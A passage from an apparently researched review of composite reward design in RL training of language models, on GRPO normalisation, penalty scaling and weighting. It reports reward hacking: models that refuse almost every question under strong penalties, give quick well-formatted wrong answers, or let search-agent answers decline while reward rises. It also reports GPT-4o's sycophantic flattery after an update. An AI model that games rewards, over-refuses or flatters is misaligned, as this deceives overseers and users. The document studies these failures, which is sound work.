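
| Model and test | Accuracy | Share of outputs breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same source | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.23 → 0.05 |
| Qwen, different benchmark | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.20 |
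| Llama, same source | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.11 → 0.06 |
| Llama, different benchmark | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.32 → 0.36 |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen follow the format, and its accuracy did not fall. For Llama, the benefit was small on familiar questions, and there was none on unfamiliar ones. Each test had 200 questions, so the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

Tarek and Beheshti also counted violations with the same rules that triggered the penalties, so their measure of success is close to the training reward. A reasoning block full of irrelevant text would probably pass both rules. Fifteen human reviewers preferred the penalized Llama model's responses to the original Llama model's, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

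Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, compared three length penalties of different strictness. Their model watches a video and lists the emotions a person shows. The accuracy reward ignored synonyms, and a longer list was more likely to include the correct emotions, so the model learned to write long, repetitive lists. The researchers therefore multiplied the accuracy reward by a factor that falls when the list is longer than the correct one. For a list of eight words where the correct list has four, the three factors are:

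- 1/(8 − 4 + 1) = 0.20 for the strictest
- 4/8 = 0.50 for the middle one
- log 4 / log 8 = 0.67 for the most lenient

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the test score only slightly, from 68.39 without a penalty to 68.05 with the most lenient one, 67.79 with the middle one and 67.60 with the strictest. Lian and colleagues advise against the strictest because it caused what they call reward degradation, but they report only whether this occurred, not how severe it was. The order of strictness can also reverse. If the correct list has a single word, the supposedly lenient factor is zero for any longer list, because log 1 is 0.

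None of the three factors encourages the model to output an empty list. A list at or below the correct length gets a factor of 1, so shortening it further doesn't increase the factor. The factor also multiplies the accuracy reward, so a list that matches no correct emotion earns nothing, however short it is. A length penalty subtracted from the total reward doesn't have this protection.

### Where helpful and harmful penalties differ

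The experiments with wrong-answer penalties used models of very different accuracy, so a penalty of 10 in one may be milder than a penalty of 3 in another. Dividing each penalty by the number of right answers per wrong one puts them on a common scale, on which answering everything breaks even at 1:

| Experiment | Penalty | Right answers per wrong one | Penalty on common scale | Questions declined |
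|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama with documents | 1 | 1.12 | 0.9 | 24% |
| *Honesty Is a Race* | 2.93 | 2.34 | 1.25 | about 6% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, MATH | 10 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 34% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen without documents | 1 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 66% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, puzzles | 10 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 10% of easy, over 95% of hard |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, puzzles | 20 | 5.2 | 3.8 | all, according to the main text |
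| *Honesty Is a Race* | 9.38 | 2.34 | 4 | at least 99% |

Models in runs with values up to 1.9 kept answering some questions, while those at the two settings near 4 ended up refusing all or almost all of them. This pattern comes from a handful of small models and may not hold generally. The runs also differ in length, and for the puzzles and MATH the ratio is based on the accuracy of the model trained without a penalty, because the accuracy at the start of training is not available. If a model was less accurate at the start, it faced a harsher penalty than the table suggests.

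The effect of a penalty also depends on the mix of questions. In Che and colleagues' control run, the model kept answering when the hard questions no longer contributed to the reward-based updates, even though the easy questions and the KL penalty were the same. A penalty that is safe on one training set can therefore cause a collapse on another with more questions that the model gets wrong. Selective refusal also takes time to learn. With a penalty of 10 on the puzzles, the model declined nearly everything at step 80 but later became more selective.

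The format and length penalties carried less risk of this kind because the model gained little or nothing by refusing. In Tarek and Beheshti's reward, a right answer earns 1 and the penalty for revealing an answer early is at most 0.5, so a right answer revealed early still earns more than a wrong one in perfect format. In Lian and colleagues' reward, the model could avoid the length penalty completely by giving a list of the right length.

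Jain and colleagues' pessimistic résumé screener cannot be included in this comparison because its penalties and its accuracy at the time are unknown. Their final reward does resemble the safer designs in one respect, because it deducts 2 points for rejecting a suitable applicant and so penalizes a model that rejects everyone.

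## How does normalising rewards within a group change what a penalty does?

GRPO computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A penalty on one rollout changes both the mean and the standard deviation, so it also changes the advantage of every other rollout in the group.

### One penalty in a group of eight

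Suppose a group has eight rollouts, four right and four wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong answers get −1. Now suppose one wrong answer also has a serious fault and earns −10. The mean falls to −0.75 and the standard deviation rises to about 3.53. The penalised answer now gets an advantage of −2.62, right answers get +0.50, and the three other wrong answers get +0.21.

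| Reward for the faulty answer | Right answers | Other wrong answers | Faulty answer | Gap between right and other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| −4 | +0.63 | 0.00 | −2.53 | 0.63 |
| −10 | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| −100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 strengthens the push against the faulty answer by only a third, but it shrinks the gap in normalised reward between right and wrong answers by four fifths. Once the penalty exceeds the number of right answers, which is 4 here, the group mean falls below zero and the update reinforces wrong answers that don't incur the penalty.

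That reinforcement is partly unavoidable, because probability taken from the faulty answer has to go to other answers. The smaller gap does more harm, because at 0.28 the model learns about a seventh as much about correctness from the group as it did without the penalty.

### Why a larger penalty soon stops working

The advantage of a penalized rollout has a lower limit. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and their squares add up to n, the number of rollouts. If one advantage is −a, the others add up to a, and their squares add up to at least a²/(n − 1). Therefore

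a² + a²/(n − 1) ≤ n, which gives a ≤ √(n − 1)

In a group of eight rollouts, no penalty can push an advantage below −2.65. The limit is −3.87 for groups of 16 and −7.94 for groups of 64. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives the size of the limit as (n − 1)/√n, which applies when the software divides by n − 1 rather than n in calculating the standard deviation. That makes the limit −2.47 for eight rollouts.

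Normalisation can also cancel a penalty completely. If all four wrong answers earn −10, the group contains only two reward values, and the advantages return to +1 and −1. So under a scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −c for an error, the size of c affects only groups that contain all three outcomes.

A large penalty can still work well if the fault soon becomes rare. Ichihara and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama to translate English into readable Chinese, and the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. When they added a penalty of 10 for such outputs, the share fell to 1.2%. A language-model judge preferred the model trained with the penalty to the original in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 33.2% without the penalty.

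If every prompt had the same fault rate, about 72% of groups of eight would contain a non-Chinese output when that rate was 14.7%, but only about 9% would when it was 1.2%. The penalty does not affect the advantages in groups without a non-Chinese output. A fault that the model cannot learn to avoid would keep appearing and hiding the difference between right and wrong answers.

### Small rewards can become large advantages

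Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences. If all eight rollouts in a group fail the task but four earn 0.01 more for being slightly shorter, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The update then favours brevity as strongly as it would favour correctness if four rollouts had succeeded and four had failed.

Wang tested a similar case with models on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. Each group had four attempts. Success earned 10 and failure 0, and the model could earn a small extra reward for correctly predicting what it would observe next. When all four attempts failed, only the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions distinguished them.

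Wang trained models with prediction-reward coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Advantages reached about 7 to 9 in all three runs, and the final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%. The limit on advantages was about 14, because the software normalised all the steps of the four attempts together, up to 200 values. The models learned to make almost perfect predictions in situations where little changed. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of a model trained without the prediction reward.

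Models trained with the same division and the same invalid-action penalty, but without the prediction reward, did not collapse. Collapse therefore required both amplification and a small reward that the model could keep raising without doing the task.

### When every rollout is the same rejection

If all eight rollouts give the same rejection and each reward component gives them all the same score, all their advantages are zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this advantage collapse and warns that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while it happens.

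Normalising rewards within a group weakens a safeguard in the résumé-screening reward of Jain and colleagues, which deducts 2 points for rejecting a suitable applicant. All the rollouts in a group concern the same applicant. If they all reject a suitable applicant and their other scores match, they all lose 2 points, and GRPO cancels the deduction when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

The training logs in *CIGPO* (2026), a paper on models that read evidence over several turns, show a deadlock of this kind. By step 200, every rollout broke the format rules and earned a reward of −2.0. Every advantage was therefore zero, as was the part of the loss that depends on the reward, and a larger format penalty would not have changed this.

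*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) shows that any KL penalty is the only term left in the update for such a group. But the penalty is often weak or absent, and Che and colleagues found that its effect fades in a collapsed model. Updates from other prompts can also change the policy.

A model that has learned to reject can recover if it occasionally samples an acceptance. If it accepts 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight contain an acceptance. When exactly one of the eight rollouts accepts, and the acceptance is correct, that rollout gets the highest possible advantage, +2.65. *TRiMS* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, treats such a large advantage for a lone success as a source of instability, and reduces it by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's.

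Groups with equal rewards are common even in training that has not collapsed, because rollouts that are all correct also get equal rewards, and therefore zero advantages. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) measured how often such groups occurred on 100 fixed prompts while an 8-billion-parameter model learned both to answer and to write scoring criteria. They made up 27–32% of groups at checkpoints up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000.

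*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies for groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, including replacing them with newly sampled groups and computing an advantage from the model's uncertainty about each token. Replacement works only while the model still produces some groups in which rewards differ. *CIGPO* instead adds rewards for useful intermediate steps, so that attempts with equally bad endings can still receive different rewards.

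*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) links equal-reward groups to sudden drops in output length and accuracy when developers add length penalties. Equal rewards give every output in a group zero advantage, which can keep a policy in a bad state but can't move it there. Other groups, in which shorter outputs earned more, must have started the drops.

### Normalising each component separately

Two methods, MO-GRPO (Ichihara and colleagues) and GDPO (Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026), normalise each reward component within the group before adding the components together. *GDPO* adds a second normalisation across the whole training batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add components.

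Applying this to the group of eight means treating correctness and the penalty as separate components. Correctness is 1 for four rollouts and 0 for the other four. The penalty is −10 for one rollout and 0 for the other seven.

| | Right answers | Other wrong answers | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness advantage | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty advantage | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Sum | +1.38 | −0.62 | −3.65 |

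The gap between right and ordinary wrong answers is 2 again, and the ordinary wrong answers have a negative advantage. GDPO's batch step then rescales all the values in the batch.

But a penalty of 0.1 gives the same table, because seven rollouts still share one value, the eighth is still lower, and normalisation removes the size of the difference. A trivial fault and a dangerous one therefore have the same effect when each is the only fault in its group. If both occur in the same group and are penalised in the same reward component, normalisation preserves their relative sizes, but the dangerous fault can lower the mean so much that the rollout with the trivial fault ends up above it.

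To make one fault count more than the other, the designer has to put the two faults in separate components and weight each component after normalisation. The faulty answer gets −1.26 before any batch step if the penalty component has a weight of 0.1, and −8.94 if it has a weight of 3. The gap between right answers and ordinary wrong ones is 2 at either weight, but at a weight of 3 the ordinary wrong answers again have a slightly positive advantage.

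Normalising each reward component separately can restore a training signal when rollouts in a group have the same total reward but different component scores, a case that is part of what Yuan and colleagues call reward-profile collapse. But if all eight rollouts in a group are rejected with identical component scores, they still get zero advantage in every component.

GDPO's batch step enlarges the advantages in groups whose responses receive unequal rewards. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that, with one reward component, the step multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number with unequal rewards. If three quarters of the groups have equal rewards, the advantages in the rest are twice what GRPO would give.

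### What the experiments found

Ichihara and colleagues first tried MO-GRPO on a simulated choice among 50 options, with three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The researchers then compared the methods on translation, including a variant called Dr. GRPO that subtracts the mean but leaves out the division. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model to the original:

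| Model and target language | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

MO-GRPO did best in every row. However, Qwen's two reward scores for Japanese were almost the same as the original model's, so the judge's 88.8% preference must be based largely on qualities that neither reward measured. The researchers did not compare the judge's preferences with those of human readers.

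They also tried dividing each component by a fixed standard deviation, estimated once from older data. This also avoided the reward hacking, and they conclude that a reasonable scale for each reward matters more than normalising every group. A fixed divisor would also preserve the difference between a penalty of 0.1 and one of 10, but it needs a separate measurement before training and may not suit data from other domains.

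Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where the model has to name the right software function and supply its inputs in a set format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and GRPO 30.2%. The output was in the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO was ahead by 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

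Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation is not a reliable remedy. Wang's agents recovered after this change, but in the tool-calling task the smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format. Removing the division preserves the size of a penalty, but it also leaves the reward components on their original scales, which in the tool-calling task were −3 to 3 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format.

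On mathematics, Liu and colleagues combined a reward for correct answers with one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO gave fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in 10, with one tie. Accuracy on AIME 2024 shows both the benefit and its limit:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
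| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO while shortening the answers, but none of the models improved on this benchmark. Explicit weights also had less effect than one would expect from the arithmetic. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length limit being much easier to meet than the requirement to answer correctly.

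Comparisons by other researchers show smaller gains. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report that their model for answering questions about images was 2% more accurate on average when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. *CorrGRPO* compared the two methods on code generation with seven reward components. Average pass rates were within 0.2 percentage points of each other for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO's was 1.6 points higher at 7 billion. The researchers were proposing a rival method, so they had no stake in a good result for GDPO.

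### A practitioner's contrary report

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four failed attempts to normalise reward components separately. The task was to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The five components were answer accuracy, grounding in the retrieved text, search cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. None of the attempts matched an earlier model that Verma had trained on a single combined reward, in which the other components counted only when the answer was good enough.

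| Attempt | Setup | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five separately normalised components | Failed |
| G2 | Components for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable |
| G3 | Strategy components conditional on correctness | No learning, ran out of memory around step 213 |
| G4 | Components based on marginal benefit under a budget | No learning by about step 250 |

These results are only weak evidence about Nvidia's method. Verma also calls the algorithm GDPO, but the name stands for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and the book warns readers not to confuse the two. The book lists the stopping points of G1 and G2 as "not measured" and gives no accuracy figures for any of the four models. The successful model also used Clip-Cov, which limits updates on certain tokens to keep outputs varied, so it may have differed from the failed ones in more than its normalisation.

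Verma argues that accuracy, grounding and cost rise and fall together, so normalising them separately produces updates that partly cancel. This is only partly convincing, because accuracy and grounding reinforce each other if both rise with better searching. The updates cancel when more searching raises those two scores and lowers the three that favour economy.

According to a formula from Ichihara and colleagues, when components are normalised and equally weighted and groups are very large, a component's correlation with the advantage is proportional to 1 plus the sum of its correlations with the other components. If accuracy has a correlation of +0.5 with grounding and −0.5 with each of the three economy scores, the result is 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the update has no overall tendency to favour accurate answers. Giving accuracy a weight of 3 changes the first term from 1 to 3 and the result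 to 2. Verma's method allowed weights, but the book does not give the values used in these runs.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the general objection that conflicting rewards are still added together before the update, even if they are normalised first. One of Ichihara and colleagues' own experiments is consistent with this. They combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost where they started, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome for two equally important goals, but a developer who cared mainly about the reward-model score would see no improvement. They acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong for goals of unequal importance, such as safety and style.

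## How can the total reward rise while the task gets worse?

A weighted sum rises whenever the weighted gains in some components exceed the weighted losses in others. A model can therefore receive a higher total reward while getting more answers wrong, if its formatting improves enough to outweigh the loss. This can happen even without an oversized penalty. Yuan and colleagues observed it with three sensible, equally weighted components, each scored from 0 to 1.

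### Five steps of training on mathematics

The researchers used GRPO with groups of eight rollouts to train two models on 10,000 maths problems. The reward had three components:

- Accuracy was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.
- Format was 1 if the output consisted of a reasoning block followed by an answer block, with nothing else around them, and 0 otherwise.
- Length was 1 for outputs of up to 2,800 tokens and fell linearly to 0 at 3,000 tokens, where generation stopped.

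In the run that they examine most closely, the total rose by more than a third between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell by almost two thirds:

| | Step 35 | Step 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.258 | 0.090 | −0.168 |
| Format and length together | 1.187 | 1.883 | +0.696 |
| Total | 1.445 | 1.973 | +0.528 |

(The middle row is the total minus accuracy.) The outputs also became much shorter. Wrong answers that were well formatted and short enough (reward profile [0,1,1]) quickly became the most common kind of output. They earn 2 of the 3 available points.

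### Why a quick guess can earn more than a careful attempt

A hard problem may require long reasoning, and the model may reach the 3,000-token limit before it closes the reasoning block and gives an answer. It then loses all three points, while a quick guess is almost certain to earn two.

Suppose a group of eight contains three long attempts and five quick guesses. One long attempt finishes with the right answer, the other two run out of tokens, and all the guesses are wrong. The table compares the advantages under the composite reward with those under accuracy alone:

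| Rollouts | Profile | Total | Advantage, composite reward | Advantage, accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 long attempt, right | [1,1,1] | 3 | +1.39 | +2.65 |
| 2 long attempts, unfinished | [0,0,0] | 0 | −1.64 each | −0.38 each |
| 5 quick guesses, wrong | [0,1,1] | 2 | +0.38 each | −0.38 each |

Under the composite reward, the advantages of the long attempts add up to −1.89 and those of the guesses to +1.89. If accuracy were the only reward, the signs would be reversed. So the composite reward favours guessing, even though the only right answer came from a long attempt.

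The same comparison works with expected rewards. Let f be the probability that a long attempt finishes in time, p the probability that it is right if it finishes, and q the probability that a quick guess is right. The long attempt earns f(2 + p) on average and the guess earns 2 + q, so the long attempt pays only if

f > (2 + q) / (2 + p)

If p is 1 and q is 0.1, a long attempt has to finish at least 70% of the time. If accuracy were the only component, 10% would be enough.

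Test results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of the two models, fit this calculation. Yuan and colleagues tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on two smaller sets from the AMC and AIME competitions. Before training, its length scores, which roughly indicate how often it finished in time, were 86.5%, 56.9% and 25.8%. Its accuracy was close to these scores, at 86.4%, 55.3% and 26.0%, so it was probably right in most cases where it finished.

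With a threshold of 70%, long attempts would raise the expected reward on MATH-500 but not on the other two sets. After training, the model had lost about a sixth of its correct answers on MATH-500 (leaving accuracy at 72.0%), almost two fifths on AMC (33.8%) and three quarters on AIME (6.8%). Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they note that harder problems more often make a model reach the token limit before it has closed the required tags.

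### Profile aliasing and shortcut lock-in

Yuan and colleagues divide the failure into two parts. One is profile aliasing, the ties described earlier in which different reward profiles have the same total. Here the wrong answer [0,1,1] ties with [1,0,1], a right answer in the wrong format.

This can lead to shortcut lock-in. Format and length scores improve first because a small change in behaviour is enough to raise them, and because almost every group contains some outputs that score better on them than others. As short, well-formatted outputs become more common, correct answers become rarer, so the accuracy component can affect the update less often.

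The accuracy figures from steps 35 and 40 give an idea of the scale. If all problems were equally hard, about 9% of groups of eight would contain no right answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and about 47% would contain none at 0.090. Accuracy contributes nothing to the advantages in such groups. (Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes both shares larger.)

The model could still learn to answer correctly, because a right answer that is also short and well formatted earns a reward of 3. But on hard problems, the model would usually have to reason at length to find that answer, and training has made long reasoning rare.

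### Changing the weights or the algorithm

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B with weights that favoured accuracy, and with two other algorithms. One was GDPO, which normalises each component separately, and the other was GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The table gives averages over the three test sets, in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
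|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GRPO, weights 1.5 : 0.75 : 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 |

All four trained models were less accurate than the original. The original model's longer reasoning gave more right answers even under the 3,000-token limit used in both training and testing.

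Doubling the weight of accuracy relative to each of the other components recovered less than half of the 18 points that GRPO had lost. In the calculation above, these weights lower the threshold for a long attempt from 70% to 55%. That is just below the share of AMC problems that the original model finished in time, but far above the 26% for AIME. To lower the threshold to 26%, accuracy would need to weigh about 4.7 times as much as the other two components combined. Yuan and colleagues did not try such a ratio with fixed weights. Their remedy changes the weights during training.

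GDPO reached almost the same mean score as GRPO with equal weights, but its accuracy was 15 points higher. A developer who looked only at the mean would have seen no reason to prefer GDPO. With PPO, the model kept more of its original accuracy but learned less about format, and its length score did not improve.

These figures come from single training runs. The AIME set has only 30 problems, each repeated 32 times, so the fall in accuracy there corresponds to going from solving about eight problems to solving two. The MATH-500 result is much firmer. Correct answers fell from 432 to 360, far more than the choice of test problems could explain, although another training run might have given a different result.

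### When equal weights did less harm

The second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, became more accurate with the same reward and equal weights. Its average accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%, and its format score from 19.9% to 97.8%. One likely reason is that its accuracy had much less room to fall, since it solved only 21% of the MATH-500 problems before training. It solved 36% afterwards, but its accuracy on AIME fell from 0.6% to zero.

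Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with a reward that weighted correctness and citation quality equally. They used two datasets. ASQA has factual questions, and its correctness score depends on whether the answer contains certain short phrases. ELI5 has open-ended questions, and its correctness score depends on whether the answer supports the claims in a reference answer.

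| Model and dataset | Correctness | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ASQA | 52.1 → 58.8 | 57.9 → 82.8 |
| Llama, ASQA | 45.8 → 60.0 | 54.7 → 90.3 |
| Qwen, ELI5 | 22.2 → 18.0 | 39.0 → 44.6 |
| Llama, ELI5 | 21.7 → 14.8 | 38.9 → 71.7 |

Correctness and citation scores both rose on ASQA, but on ELI5 correctness fell while citations improved. The ELI5 test had only 200 questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. In one output, the retrieved passages contained the answer, "Rob Davies", and the model cited the relevant document, but it wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry and never gave the name.

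In a third experiment, a reward model rated responses to general requests on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With equal weights on the three ratings, Qwen's scores rose by 18 to 23 points on each. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so the model could hardly raise one by lowering another. However, the same reward model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the gains don't confirm that the responses improved.

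Equal weights are therefore riskiest when the components compete and the model can satisfy the easy ones much sooner than the hard one. In the maths experiment, reasoning competed with format and length for the same 3,000 tokens.

### A search agent that gave worse answers for more reward

Verma reports a similar divergence in a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was a plain weighted sum of the same five components that Verma later tried to normalise separately. The correctness score measured how far the words of the answer overlapped with those of the reference answer, and the grounding score how far they overlapped with the retrieved passages. The other three components were penalties for the number of searches, for repetitive queries and for malformed tool calls. All the components except correctness counted in full whether or not the answer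 was right. Verma measured the model's real progress by exact match, the share of answers that agree with the reference, on questions held out from training:

| Step | Training reward | Exact match | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% | grounding improving |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% | grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | collapsed | poor | outputs became too long and ran into the limit |
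| 1,416 | collapsed again | poor | after Verma had doubled the length limit |

Suppose grounding had a weight of 0.2 and rose from 50% to 88%, which would add 0.076 to the reward. If the correctness score fell by 0.069, as much as exact match did, the total reward would still rise.

At step 1,000 the model made about one search per question, which suggests a different shortcut from the frequent searching Verma describes. A single search keeps the search penalty low, cannot repeat an earlier query, and still retrieves a passage whose words the model can reuse in its answer, so it would score well on four of the five components. But one search would often not be enough to answer questions that require two or three facts from different pages.

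The text and the table also differ on when reward and accuracy diverged. The text gives step 1,302, but the table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. The breakdown at step 1,302 was more general, and the training reward collapsed too.

That breakdown returned after the length limit was doubled, so Verma concludes that the structure of the reward caused it. The second collapse makes the length limit an unlikely root cause, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as the loss of output variety that Verma found in other runs. A plain sum also doesn't always lead to complete collapse. In a later comparison, a model trained on one kept working, although its results were worse or declined.

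Verma also argues that changing the weights would only move the problem, because a wrong answer could still earn the other components, so the next version of the reward made those components depend on correctness. The maths experiment partly supports this argument, since weights that favoured accuracy reduced the damage but did not prevent it. A model that rarely finds the right answer will still gain by earning the easier rewards, unless the reward for correctness is large enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

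### Correctness alone also failed

Removing the extra components did not solve the problem. When Verma trained the agent on the correctness score alone, it made more and more searches without answering better. Training stalled, and Verma stopped the run around step 600. Training did not stall under the same conditions when the reward had several components.

According to Verma, a single reward component eventually gives every rollout the same score, which leaves every advantage at zero. With several components, the rollouts may still differ in grounding or number of searches, so the updates continue.

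This benefit comes with the risk seen in the maths experiment. When correctness does not vary within a group, the other components alone determine the direction of the update. They can keep a model active and discourage useless searches, but they can also lead it towards outputs that use few resources and are well grounded but not necessarily correct. Whether they help depends on how often such groups occur and on whether the behaviour they reward also leads to right answers.

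The searches may have a simpler explanation than the loss of variety in the reward. An extra search occasionally helps the correctness score and rarely hurts it, so without a penalty nothing limits the number of searches. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, because it removed all four extra components at once. Verma began a run that removed only the search penalty but paused it around step 250, too early for a result.

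### How far one practitioner's runs can be trusted

Verma is unusually open about failed runs and weak measurements. Early in the project, the tests had only about 36 questions per dataset, so each score had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. If the two exact-match figures in the table are averages over six such tests, the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% means about 15 fewer right answers out of 216, which could still be due to chance.

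Two larger evaluations of a later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. That gap is bigger than the fall in the table, and Verma had not found the reason for it.

Repeated training runs of the same setup also vary, with a standard deviation that Verma estimates at about 5 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 16 runs of each setup to confirm a 5-point difference and about 99 to confirm a 2-point difference. Verma admits that most of the project's own 2-point gains did not meet this standard. The search agent is therefore a useful illustration of reward rising while accuracy falls, but Yuan and colleagues' result on MATH-500 is much stronger evidence that this happens.

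### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem may have reached ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it did too much to please users. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

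OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes rate agreeable responses more highly, so the new signal probably increased the sycophancy further. The other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed them separately.

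Adding a new reward signal can reverse which answer scores higher, even if the old signal doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while a new user-rating signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. With the primary signal alone, the frank answer leads by 0.2. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 1.2 to 1.1. The flattering answer leads whenever the user-rating signal's weight is more than two thirds of the primary signal's.

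Adding a component can also reduce the influence of an existing one across all responses. Under the correlation formula given earlier for GRPO, adding a second component with the same spread lowers the first one's correlation with the advantage from 1 to about 0.71 if the two are independent. If the two have a correlation of −0.3, it falls to about 0.59. OpenAI does not name the algorithm it used for GPT-4o, so these figures only illustrate how a signal can lose influence while its weight stays the same.

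The tests before release gave little warning. The model generally did well in evaluations on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

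The A/B test was a weak check for this fault because OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had realized that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

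OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, their values during training, or a precise description of the primary signal. It also did not report retraining the model with only the user ratings removed. Its explanation is plausible, and OpenAI has the best access to the data, but outsiders cannot check how much of the change came from the new signal and how much from the rest of the update. They also cannot tell whether the primary score fell during training, as accuracy did in the maths experiment, or only rose less than it would have without the new signal.

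## Why do these failures count as misspecification?

A composite reward is misspecified if its designer would not endorse the policy that earns the highest expected reward among those the model could learn.

The test covers only policies the model could learn, so the same reward can pass it for one model and fail it for another. Under a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, refusing everything was best for the earlier model that was right 80% of the time, but it would not be best for a model that could learn to avoid errors.

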